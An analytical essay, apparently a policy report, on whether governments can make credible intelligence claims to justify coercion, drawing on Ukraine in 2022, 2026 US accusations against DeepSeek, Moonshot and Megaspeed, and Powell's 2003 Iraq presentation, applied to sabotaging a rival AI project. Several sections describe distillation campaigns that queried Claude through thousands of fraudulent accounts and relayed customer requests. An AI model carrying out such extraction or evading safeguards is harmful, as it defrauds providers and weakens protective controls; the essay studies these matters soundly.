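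Riemer doubts that the West was trying to deter Russia at all. He reasons that governments expecting to fight would have protected their best sources for the war, so publishing the intelligence suggested that they had already ruled out force. But a government that is unwilling to fight may still hope to deter an opponent with publicity and the threat of sanctions.

Jones considers it unfair to blame the disclosures for failing to prevent the war. Biden had publicly ruled out sending American troops, Russia had built up financial reserves against sanctions, and Putin expected a quick victory. Burns returned from Moscow in November, a month before the leak to the *Washington Post*, believing that Putin had already made up his mind. If Burns was right, the public campaign never had much chance of succeeding.

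The disclosures might still have changed the timing of the invasion. Blinken was convinced that the United States had delayed it by calling Putin out in public. Riemer suggests that, if Putin was determined to invade, publicity may have led him to attack sooner. Another possible explanation is that China had asked Russia to wait until the Beijing Winter Olympics were over, as Western officials told journalists. The Games ended four days before the attack. Without Russian records, there is no good way to choose between these accounts.

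### Spoiling the pretexts

Exposure was more likely to stop the plots than the war, because a false-flag attack depends on secrecy and an invasion by 150,000 soldiers does not. In Seto's account, exposure by an opponent is supposed to delay an operation because the planners then have to move their people, change their methods and look for the leak.

Riemer writes that the revelations seem to have led Russia to cancel, or at least change, its plans for a pretext and for a new government in Kyiv. Ukrainian resistance is a simpler explanation for the change in plans for a new government, since Russia could hardly install one in a city it had failed to capture. Jones says more cautiously that the releases probably disrupted and delayed Russian plans. He adds that American agencies intercepted messages in which Russian operatives worried about how much Washington knew. These intercepts are the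 most direct evidence of disruption, but they are themselves secret intelligence that reached the public through the press.

Russia kept offering pretexts despite the disclosures. In the last days before the invasion, according to Jones, it blamed Ukraine for a car bombing in the east and accused it of staging a radioactive incident. The disclosures probably prepared audiences to distrust such stories. Dylan and Maguire believe that "fence-sitting" audiences could see that Moscow was denying an invasion while building a case for one. They leave the question of whether Moscow changed any of its plans to future historians with access to Russian sources.

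### Why Paris and Berlin doubted the warning

When Haines briefed NATO in November, the ambassadors of Britain, Canada and the Baltic states agreed with her. French and German officials disagreed. They saw no good reason for Russia to intervene and pointed out that the force on the border was too small to occupy Ukraine. Others at the meeting thought the build-up was an exercise or a way to frighten Kyiv. The doubters asked for more proof and received some, but the Americans held back most of the raw intelligence to protect its sources.

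French analysts had plenty of information about the troops. General Thierry Burkhard, then chief of the French defence staff, later said they had expected a conquest of Ukraine to have a "monstrous cost" and had thought Russia had other options. They were right about the cost but wrongly assumed that Putin had made the same calculation. Dylan and Maguire add that French officials had been wary of Anglo-American intelligence since Iraq and knew that the campaign was partly an attempt to influence them. President Macron and Chancellor Scholz also wanted to keep their options open for talks with Putin. France publicly suggested almost until the last day that no invasion was coming, and the head of French military intelligence later lost his job. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv for meetings when the attack began.

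After about a month of classified briefings and telephone calls, the allies agreed to plan together in case the intelligence was accurate, even though they still disagreed about it. This was probably the most useful thing the Americans achieved with their allies before the war, and they achieved it largely in private, before most of the public releases. The agreement also shows that allies can act on a warning without believing it, as long as the action requires little of them.

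Publicity may have added to the pressure on Scholz. In December his new government hoped for a fresh start with Moscow and described Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia, as a private business project. By mid-February he was warning of serious consequences and had called Russia's talk of genocide in eastern Ukraine "ridiculous". Dylan and Maguire attribute some of the change to pressure from journalists, legislators and campaigners roused by the disclosures. But the Russian force was growing in the same weeks, so Scholz might have hardened his position without the disclosures. He still refused to threaten the pipeline in public until Russia recognised two breakaway regions of Ukraine as independent on 21 February.

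### Getting sanctions ready

The warning gave governments time to prepare. Biden told the US Treasury that he wanted sanctions that would seriously hurt Russia while sparing allies as much as possible, and on 7 December he warned Putin of severe economic consequences. A White House team worked through the first two weeks of an imagined invasion, including the possibility that Russia would cut off Europe's gas. None of this planning required public disclosure, and officials largely did it using secret intelligence alone.

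Governments had a reason to make their intelligence public, because sanctions on Russia would also hurt voters and companies at home. Dylan and Maguire argue that the disclosures built support for sanctions and made it harder for critics to call the sanctions Western aggression. Riemer counts the united front against Russia, and the painful sanctions that came with it, among the West's biggest achievements in the crisis. He credits the disclosures with establishing a clear story in which Putin was the aggressor.

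The story may well have helped, but television coverage showed who the aggressor was within hours of the attack, and nobody knows how Europeans would have reacted to the same invasion without the disclosures. Their contribution therefore can't be measured. Harrington, writing five days after the invasion, thought it tempting to credit them with rallying the West but impossible to know. Later accounts add testimony from officials, such as Burns's statement that American intelligence "helped cement the solidarity of the Alliance". Burns was in a position to know, but he was also describing his own agency's work.

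### Kyiv's dilemma

The Ukrainian government had the most at stake, and for months it was among the hardest to convince. When Blinken privately warned President Zelensky in early November, Zelensky found the information too vague and wondered why, if the danger was so urgent, the United States had not sent better weapons. Later that month Dmytro Kuleba, the foreign minister, asked American officials for details and got none.

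Ukraine's military intelligence service largely agreed with the Americans. Its chief, Kyrylo Budanov, said publicly in November that Russia was likely to attack in January or February. Zelensky's hesitation was therefore partly political. He feared that talk of war would cause panic and wreck the economy, and that a full mobilisation would let Putin claim Ukraine was provoking a fight. Each new American warning added to the panic and the economic harm, and in January Zelensky asked Biden to tone down the messages. Ukrainian commanders also expected the main attack in the east, where fighting had continued since 2014, and thought the Russian troops north of Kyiv were a diversion.

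Specific intelligence shared in secret helped Ukraine more than public disclosure did. On 12 January Burns told Zelensky in person that Russia intended to seize Hostomel airport, northwest of Kyiv, and fly in troops to capture the capital. On 22 February American officials took 15 minutes to clear a final warning for Kuleba. He told Zelensky to prepare the country for war, and later said the warning had covered the Russian units that were ready to attack, their targets and the order of events. Jones credits American intelligence with helping Ukrainian forces repel the assault on Hostomel. No government would have published such details of the Russian plan beforehand, because Russia could have changed it. The public disclosures also did real harm.

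### How far the comparison with AI goes

Seto warns against assuming that similar disclosures would work in other conflicts, because these ones benefited from unusual conditions and from eight years of close NATO cooperation against Russia. This warning applies especially to AI.

Satellites could photograph the army that Russia had to move to the border before invading Ukraine, but a company could start an intelligence recursion without any change that a satellite would detect. There is also no obvious AI equivalent of the field hospital, a visible preparation that makes little sense unless its owner plans to do something dangerous. A company would need a new substation to run a popular chatbot just as much as to run an intelligence recursion.

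American officials counted Russia's forces fairly accurately but badly misjudged how they would fight, expecting Kyiv to fall within days. Jones reports that the intelligence agencies overestimated Russia's army, underestimated Ukraine's resistance and later reviewed the error. Counting chips can similarly mislead officials about an AI project's capability, as the surprise over DeepSeek-R1 suggests.

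The American and British officials who disclosed intelligence were also in a different position from a government that publishes intelligence to justify sabotaging an AI project. They were warning of another state's attack and mostly asked their audience to prepare. If the attack had not come, NATO could have shelved its plans. The heaviest sanctions they threatened would take effect only if Russia invaded, so the invasion itself would be the evidence for imposing them. A government planning sabotage asks others to accept harm that it will do itself, before anyone else can see the danger. It has more reason to exaggerate, and if it is wrong, people who were doing nothing dangerous will suffer. It could reduce this problem by using sanctions instead and tying them to something outsiders can observe, such as the opening of an undeclared data centre, but this would not work if the danger were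 a secret decision to remove human supervisors.

The last difference is that the invasion proved the warnings right. If Russia had backed down in February 2022, the French could have said that it had been bluffing, and the Americans that their warnings had worked. Dylan and Maguire call this risk a self-negating prophecy. In their example, British intelligence expected Iraq to attack newly independent Kuwait in 1961. Britain sent troops and no attack came, so the assessment looked wrong, though the troops may have deterred Iraq.

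Coercion against an AI project would run into the same problem whenever it succeeded. If State A's hackers ruin the company's training run, nobody will see what the finished system could have done. The engineer could testify, or an investigator might obtain the order to remove human supervision, and either would help to show what the company intended. But the company's other engineers could still say that the system would have been harmless, and State A could not prove otherwise. The staged video may therefore be a better parallel for AI than the troops on the border, because exposure may have stopped the video and outsiders still cannot tell whether Russia was ever going to make it.

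## What evidence has the United States shown when acting against Chinese AI companies?

In 2026 the American government made public claims about Chinese AI companies while threatening or penalising them. This is closer to State A's position than the government's 2022 release of intelligence about Russia, which was largely meant to help other countries prepare for a war. In February 2026 an official said that DeepSeek had trained a model on banned chips. In July the White House accused another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, of copying an American model and using restricted chips in Thailand. In November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips, and six other firms.

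These cases concern rule-breaking and alleged theft. Officials offered no proof in any of them that a company was about to produce a dangerous system. The cases show what the US government discloses when it wants to restrict trade, and a government would presumably need to disclose more to justify sabotage.

### DeepSeek's chips in Inner Mongolia

On 23 February a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced AI chips, which American export controls barred from China (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The model was due as soon as the following week. The official thought the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, but would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained them.

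The official who claimed that DeepSeek had used Blackwell chips was unnamed and gave no evidence. Satellite images might have shown where the data centre was, but not which chips it held. Examining the model was unlikely to help either, because the official expected DeepSeek to remove any technical signs that it had used American chips. That prediction may have been sound, but it made the claim very hard to disprove, because finding no traces of Blackwells in the model would also be consistent with it.

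The news site The Information had already reported that DeepSeek had smuggled in chips to train its next model, and Reuters presented the official's remarks as government confirmation. The confirmation adds little if both stories came from the same source, and readers could not tell whether they did.

DeepSeek did not respond. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "politicizing economic, trade, and technological issues", which left open whether DeepSeek had the chips. Two former White House officials treated the claim as true. One of them, Saif Khan, argued that Chinese companies' reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed why the United States should not approve sales of the H200, a less advanced Nvidia chip. His argument about what every Chinese company should be allowed to buy thus already relied on a claim that no outsider could check.

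### Distillation and company records

The same official said that DeepSeek's model had probably relied on distillation, training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

To distil a competitor's model directly, a company has to send it a very large number of questions, and these leave records on the competitor's computers. The best evidence is therefore often the alleged victim's commercial data, rather than open-source evidence or secret state intelligence.

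Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published an account of such records on the day the official spoke to Reuters. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The company compared internet addresses, payment methods and the technical data attached to each request, and said some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can look up the profiles but cannot see the request data, so they cannot check the match.

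Anthropic published a description of its evidence, although it wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". It had some reason to withhold the underlying records, since distillers who knew exactly how it had caught them could hide better next time. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and openly supports export controls, so a sceptical reader has good reason to want more than a description.

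Other American companies reported similar activity. Just Security traces the accusations to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service, and notes that Google had documented attempts against its own models. Because these companies keep separate records, they are unlikely to have invented the whole problem, although all of them compete with Chinese developers.

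Users found one clue themselves in January, when they noticed that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude. Anyone with access to the model could look for this behaviour. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* describes it as a sign that Moonshot had trained the model on data from Anthropic. But people post Claude's answers all over the internet, so a developer could pick them up there without querying Claude.

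In April the White House took up the accusation, mainly through Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. The Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to the headline of PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports that the State Department sent a cable asking American diplomats around the world to raise the issue with their foreign counterparts.

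### The accusation against Moonshot

On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored close to the best American models on popular tests. Technology shares in the United States fell. Six days later Kratsios posted an accusation on X that began "We have information". He alleged that Moonshot had secretly distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model, on a large scale to build K3.

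Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers containing GB300s, which are Nvidia Blackwell chips, and had used GB300s in Thailand. Stan (2026), in *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3*, quotes him as saying only that Moonshot had "likely" used the chips in Thailand to train its models. This time he named a country, but not a data centre, a seller or a date.

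Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless warned of possible sanctions the same day. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation a "heist". The Commerce Department was still investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies had gained access to American chips illegally, according to Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026).

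Many AI experts were unconvinced by the accusations, and some called them "political" and "reckless", according to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). They complained that the government had not justified its claims. They also argued that distillation is not theft of intellectual property, because nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. The government could have answered the complaint about evidence by publishing Anthropic's records, which could show that Moonshot had questioned Claude millions of times through fake accounts. But the records would not have settled whether this was theft or only fraud and a breach of Anthropic's terms of service, because that is a question of law.

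Other experts thought the accusation exaggerated what distillation can do. Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect told MarketWatch that distillation is only a small part of the training process. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, an AI researcher at New York University, pointed to K3's method of handling large amounts of data with less memory.

### Did Moonshot have only 15 days?

Moonshot's best-known defence came from an employee, Randy Xian, who wrote on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. Xian joked that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". China's Ministry of Commerce later made the same point, complaining that American officials had ignored the very short interval between the releases.

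Anthropic first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw the model, which returned on 1 July. Fable was therefore first available about five weeks before Moonshot released K3. Moonshot could have queried it for about three days in June and another fifteen in July, and could have kept training on the June answers while the model was offline.

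Three days may have been enough to collect a useful amount of data. Anthropic reported in February that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Later in the year, Anthropic measured a campaign by Alibaba that peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, a company could collect as many exchanges in little more than a day as Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in its February report.

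Xian's joke also assumes that Moonshot had to train all of K3 after Fable appeared. If Brand is right about how developers use distillation, Moonshot could have done most of the training earlier and added Fable's answers near the end. The joke therefore disproves only the claim that Moonshot built K3 from scratch out of Fable's outputs. The fuller timeline shows that some distillation from Fable was possible, but it is not evidence that any took place.

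### What the public learned afterwards

On September 8, about seven weeks after Bessent's threat, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory on distillation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as the government's most detailed public account so far. The agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, and listed the American models each had allegedly targeted.

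The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies accused Moonshot of extracting millions of exchanges from Claude and OpenAI's GPT models since mid-2025. It notes that the agencies wrote that the Chinese state was "likely" aware of the campaigns but did not allege that Beijing had directed them. An embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

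The agencies also suggested that AI companies could subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. This would be a mild form of sabotage, since a distiller would be training its model on spoiled data. The Next Web points out that nobody would have proved anything against the suspects, and that an innocent customer would have no way of knowing they had received worse answers.

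The same month, Anthropic published its own, longer account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic said that in one ten-day period Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

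If this is accurate, it strongly supports the general charge that Moonshot distilled Claude, but gives much less support to what Kratsios said about Fable. Anthropic wrote that the campaigns it had attributed to particular Chinese companies targeted its Opus models, which are less powerful than Fable, and that the vast majority of the relayed requests had gone to Opus. Only one of the distillation cases in the report involved Fable or a model of similar power. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, is the only company that Anthropic describes as targeting Fable, and it gave up after Fable's safeguards hindered its efforts.

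Kratsios may have had information that Anthropic left out. But Anthropic, the company best placed to confirm his most specific claim, published a long report on the subject and did not confirm it. People who already believed that Moonshot distils American models may not have noticed this omission, because the large numbers seem to support the whole accusation, much as the substation did for State A.

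Outsiders still could not examine the records behind Anthropic's figures. In the same report, Anthropic listed the web domains and a network address used in a dating scam, which security researchers can look up. For Moonshot, it instead gave totals, techniques and conclusions. Moonshot's customers may be better able than most to test the claim about relayed requests, since those who kept their old answers could compare them with the output of Moonshot's published models.

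Researchers could examine K3's design after Moonshot released its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on 26 July and published a technical report. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) found that K3 keeps the basic structure of an earlier Moonshot model 58 times smaller. This suggests that Moonshot built on its own engineering, but a model's structure does not show whose answers its developer used to train it.

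### Beijing's answer and the planned talks

The Chinese government first responded directly to the Moonshot accusation on 27 July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the spokesperson said that the American accusations and threats "lack any actual evidence", had no basis in law and applied a double standard. The spokesperson called them a classic case of hegemonic behaviour and promised "all measures necessary" against any that substantially harmed China's interests.

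The ministry's spokesperson in turn accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models, prefacing the claim with "as we understand it," but named no company and showed no records. The ministry also denied that Chinese companies had relied on distillation, and it defended distillation as a common practice. The two arguments are consistent, but the second would matter most if the first turned out to be false.

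The ministry used public evidence better when it cited opposition within the United States. Nearly 200 American start-ups had urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. Nvidia's chief executive also opposed a ban, though the company had an obvious interest in selling chips to China. Because Kratsios had published so little, these companies could oppose the sanctions without having to rebut any evidence.

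The accusation also put diplomacy at risk. The two governments had planned talks on AI safety for September, and Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet on 24 September. In the first days of the dispute, Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Reuters that Chinese retaliation could derail both, depending on how many companies Washington punished and how severely. Beijing was already considering whether to restrict foreign users' access to Chinese models. The three agencies still published their advisory 16 days before the presidents were due to meet.

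### Megaspeed and the risk of diversion

The Megaspeed case moved much more slowly. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, after its monitoring of the chip trade turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected a site with Singaporean law enforcement and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments set out this history in a joint statement on 17 November 2026, which Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) summarises.

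Six days later the Commerce Department filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. The requirement covers every item under American export regulations, and officials will normally refuse applications. The department cited a "significant risk" that the firms were diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users, or would do so. It did not allege that any diversion had taken place, or identify any diverted chips or any sites they had passed through.

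Journalists had made more specific claims. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) refers to reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, some for chips that may have gone to China. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), the *New York Times* reported that Speedmatrix, one of the listed firms, had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

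Megaspeed had earlier said that no verifiable evidence supported the reports about its business, and had opened an internal investigation. CNBC reported that Apex, another of the listed firms, is a subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and promised to pursue all legal avenues. This denial and the *New York Times* report could both be true, because Alibaba could have used chips that stayed in Johor without anyone smuggling them. Whether that use was allowed would depend on the export rules.

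Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said that investigations were continuing and that he did not want companies to use his country as a "conduit" around American controls. Singaporean officers had taken part in the inspection, so his government, unlike the public, did not have to rely on the rule alone. By late November, no criminal charges against Megaspeed had been reported.

The table sets out how much officials had shown by the time they made each claim or took each step.

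| Case | Official claim | Support shown at the time | Who could check it | Coercive step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | It trained a model on banned Blackwells | None, and the official was anonymous | DeepSeek, and perhaps whoever supplied the chips | None announced with the claim |
| Moonshot, July | It distilled Fable 5 to build K3 and used restricted chips in Thailand | None for Fable; for the chips, only their type and the country | Anthropic could check the distillation, and the operator of the Thai site could check the chips | Threat of sanctions the same day |
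| Megaspeed, November | It posed a significant risk of diverting chips | A history of the investigation, but not its findings | Nvidia and Singapore's authorities, and journalists in part | Entity List, with licences normally refused |

The Commerce Department took the most severe formal step, listing Megaspeed, while making the most modest claim. It alleged only a risk that the company would divert chips, so it did not have to prove that anyone had broken the rules. This was a careful way to describe an unfinished investigation, but it leaves a listed company with little to refute. Even if Megaspeed showed where all its chips are today, officials could still say that it might divert some next year.

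### The November chip rule

A week before the Megaspeed listing, the Commerce Department announced a broader measure that did not depend on proof against any particular company. Chinese developers had been able to use advanced American chips without importing them, by renting them in foreign data centres. The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires licences meant to prevent large-scale access of this kind. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including who owns them.

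According to Johnson, the rule requires sellers to obtain new licences to supply advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the commerce secretary decided that these countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to obtain the licences. The Commerce Department issued the rule without first seeking public comment.

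In July, Kratsios had presented Moonshot's use of chips in Thailand as a breach of export controls. The new rule casts some doubt on that, because the department would have had less need for it if existing controls had clearly covered rented chips. Moonshot may still have broken the older rules by acquiring servers of its own, but outsiders can't tell without knowing who owned the machines in Thailand and on what terms Moonshot used them.

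People familiar with the matter soon told The Business Times that Z.AI had missed its November target for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One of them said that better American safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. The chip rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expected to need a year or more if it lost all its computing power abroad.

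These delays are indirect evidence for part of the American case. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios had argued in April that distilled models might not hold up as companies got better at blocking distillation. A company that did not depend on distillation would have little reason to fall behind when it became harder. But the sources for the delays are anonymous, and the claim about safeguards comes from one person and concerns Z.AI. Their comments about Moonshot suggest that it relies heavily on computers outside China, which is not evidence that it copied Fable.

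### From theft to danger

Anthropic argued in February that companies that distil American models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using them for biological weapons or cyberattacks. In September it added that, in its own research, distillation had helped a model gain dangerous abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. This is a reason to worry about distilled models in general, but an outsider would have to test K3 to find out whether it was dangerous.

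Outsiders could test K3 because Moonshot had published the model. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that an independent British test found K3 far behind the leading models in cyber capabilities. The article suggests that this gap could be a sign of distillation, since a model may learn to imitate another's answers without gaining all its abilities. But a developer with fewer chips might produce the same gap without copying anyone. If a government had wanted to sabotage Moonshot's next training run as an emergency measure, the British result would have weakened its case, even if every accusation of theft was true.

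## Why would others believe the evidence, and how strong must it be?

Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of copying an American model in a post on X. A government can make such an accusation with little effort, so a sceptical listener will ask whether the government would have said the same thing if the accusation were false. If so, the accusation gives the listener no reason to change their mind.

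Game theorists call this kind of statement cheap talk. The speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it, and the listener can't check it. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same outcome. An air traffic controller believes a pilot who reports an engine fire, because the pilot gains nothing by inventing one. But a government that wants to slow a rival's AI industry gains if others think the rival is building something dangerous, whether or not that is true.

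A claim is more persuasive if making it would harm a liar more than an honest speaker. American officials who named likely dates for the invasion of Ukraine risked embarrassment within days if they were wrong. Sacrificing a source is a weaker signal of honesty than it seems, because an honest government that publishes a schedule obtained from an engineer may lose the engineer, while a government that forged the schedule has no engineer to lose. Outsiders learn more by examining the schedule than by hearing what the government gave up to release it.

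Denials are cheap too. A guilty state and an innocent one will both say that they have no forbidden project.

### Powell at the Security Council

In 2003 the American government supported its claims about Iraqi weapons with much more than bare assertion, but its main conclusions were wrong. On 5 February Colin Powell, the secretary of state, tried to persuade the United Nations Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and reviving its nuclear programme. Three months earlier the Council had given Iraq a last chance to disarm, in Resolution 1441, and inspectors were back in the country. According to the official transcript, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (2003), Powell said "These are not assertions" in a presentation that included 45 slides and three intercepted conversations.

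In one recording, an Iraqi commander told another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they came up in the wireless instructions. Powell explained this as "Don't give any evidence that we have these horrible agents." The commander had not said that, and his order would also make sense if the army was deleting an old phrase for weapons it no longer had. Diplomats who understood Arabic could follow the conversation, but they could not establish who was speaking or what the men had said before and after.

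Powell also showed satellite photographs of an ammunition depot at Taji. He said that four of its 15 bunkers held chemical weapons, citing a special security building and a decontamination truck that analysts had spotted beside them. In a second photograph, taken on 22 December as inspectors arrived, the truck was gone. Powell admitted that such pictures were "sometimes hard for the average person to interpret", so the Council had to trust American analysts about what the truck was for.

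Powell's most frightening claim was that Iraq had at least seven mobile factories for biological weapons, on perhaps 18 trucks. He had no photographs of them and instead displayed drawings that American officials had made from informants' descriptions. The main informant was an Iraqi chemical engineer who said he had supervised one of the factories and had been there when an accident killed 12 technicians. Powell cited three other sources in support, but nobody in the chamber could question any of the four.

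Powell was more candid about the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy. Most American experts thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, while other experts and the Iraqis said they were for rockets. He sided with the majority, partly because Iraq had demanded much greater precision than the United States did for similar rockets. He also claimed that Iraq had trained members of al-Qaida to use chemical or biological weapons, a story he attributed to one detainee.

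Audiences drew different conclusions from Powell's presentation. The United Nations' meeting record, *US Secretary of State Powell Presents Evidence of Iraq's Failure to Disarm* (2003), reports that several Council members asked for more time for inspections and that France proposed strengthening them. Iraq's ambassador complained in *Letter dated 19 February 2003 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (Aldouri, 2003) that he had been allowed seven minutes to answer a 90-minute presentation. In *Powell's U.N. Speech* (2003), James Phillips of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, found the case damning. He conceded that Powell had produced no "smoking gun", but argued that Powell only had to prove Iraq was failing to cooperate.

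This was partly a disagreement about what needed proof. Resolution 1441 required Iraq to cooperate, so evidence of obstruction mattered in its own right. But obstruction is much weaker evidence that the weapons existed, because officials may obstruct inspectors to protect other secrets or because they fear their own leader.

### What the inspectors found

Unlike most audiences for secret intelligence, the Security Council had inspectors in Iraq who could test parts of the case. Hans Blix led the UN commission that inspected Iraq's chemical, biological and missile sites. In his *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, he reported more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites. The inspectors had found a small number of empty chemical munitions but no weapons of mass destruction.

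Blix said that Powell's two photographs of trucks at the munitions depot were taken several weeks apart, and that the movement between them could just as easily have been routine. Iraq had declared the site and would have expected a visit. Powell suspected that someone had tipped off the Iraqis, but Blix had seen no convincing evidence, there or anywhere else, that they knew the inspectors were coming.

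Powell had called the discovery of some 2,000 pages in a scientist's home "dramatic confirmation" of hidden files. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspected nuclear sites, checked the pages. Its update of the same day, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* (IAEA, 2003), said they appeared to be the scientist's own papers. They dealt mostly with lasers, described activities and sites the agency already knew about, and changed none of its conclusions.

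Another IAEA update, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, reported on 7 March that Iraqi engineers had set the tubes' original specifications before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets, and had adjusted them while trying to revive a failing project. Design documents, purchasing records and committee minutes supported this explanation. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way. Powell had noticed something real about the tubes, but outsiders needed Iraq's records to understand it.

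Powell was right about the al-Samoud 2 missile. Experts from several countries studied Iraq's own data and unanimously concluded that it could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres. They were less sure about a large new engine test stand, which Powell had shown in an overhead image and called "clearly intended" for long-range missiles. Blix said that it could test powerful engines, but that inspectors had not yet linked it to any banned activity.

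The inspectors did not clear Iraq. One Iraqi document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for, and Blix warned against assuming either that they existed or that they did not. Powell also had good reason to distrust a search that found nothing, because in 1991 inspectors had at first found no nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and information from defectors then exposed a huge one.

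But by 2003 some of the searches were testing the intelligence. Blix reported that one of the governments' tips had led inspectors to the scientist's documents, while others had led to sites with nothing forbidden. Each failed tip was a reason to trust the remaining secret claims a little less.

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003 and found no weapons stockpiles. The WMD Commission (2005), which President Bush had appointed, told him that the intelligence agencies were "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that a Senate committee had already found that the key judgments in the main intelligence estimate behind the case for war overstated the underlying reporting or had no support in it.

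The chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, had invented his story. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, says that the German intelligence service, which controlled access to him, refused to vouch for his information or give the CIA the original transcripts of his interviews. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, the October 2002 judgment that Iraq had biological weapons rested almost entirely on him, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency had not tried to check whether he was truthful.

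The Council saw detailed drawings of the trucks but heard nothing about the German refusal. Powell could have disclosed the refusal without naming the engineer, and his listeners would have had a much better idea of how strong the evidence was.

The Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Powell’s U.N. Speech on Iraq* reports that in December 2002 the White House told the CIA to prepare a reply to Iraq's declaration that it had no banned weapons. Intelligence officials learned only in late January that Powell would use their work in a speech at the United Nations. Vice President Cheney's office sent the speechwriters a document of more than 40 pages setting out the case it wanted him to make.

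The Sun Journal reported that in July 2004 a State Department spokesman admitted some of Powell's material was flawed but insisted the "basic case" was correct, because Iraq "wanted weapons of mass destruction". That may have been true, but Powell had told the Council that Iraq already had them.

### The photographs from Cuba

Powell's presentation recalled an earlier American success. On 25 October 1962, Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, showed the Security Council photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Nilsson (2025) argues in *Intelligence and Strategic Communication* that the reputation of the American intelligence agencies made both presentations more credible. The agencies' conclusions were correct in 1962, but their error in 2003 damaged their credibility for decades.

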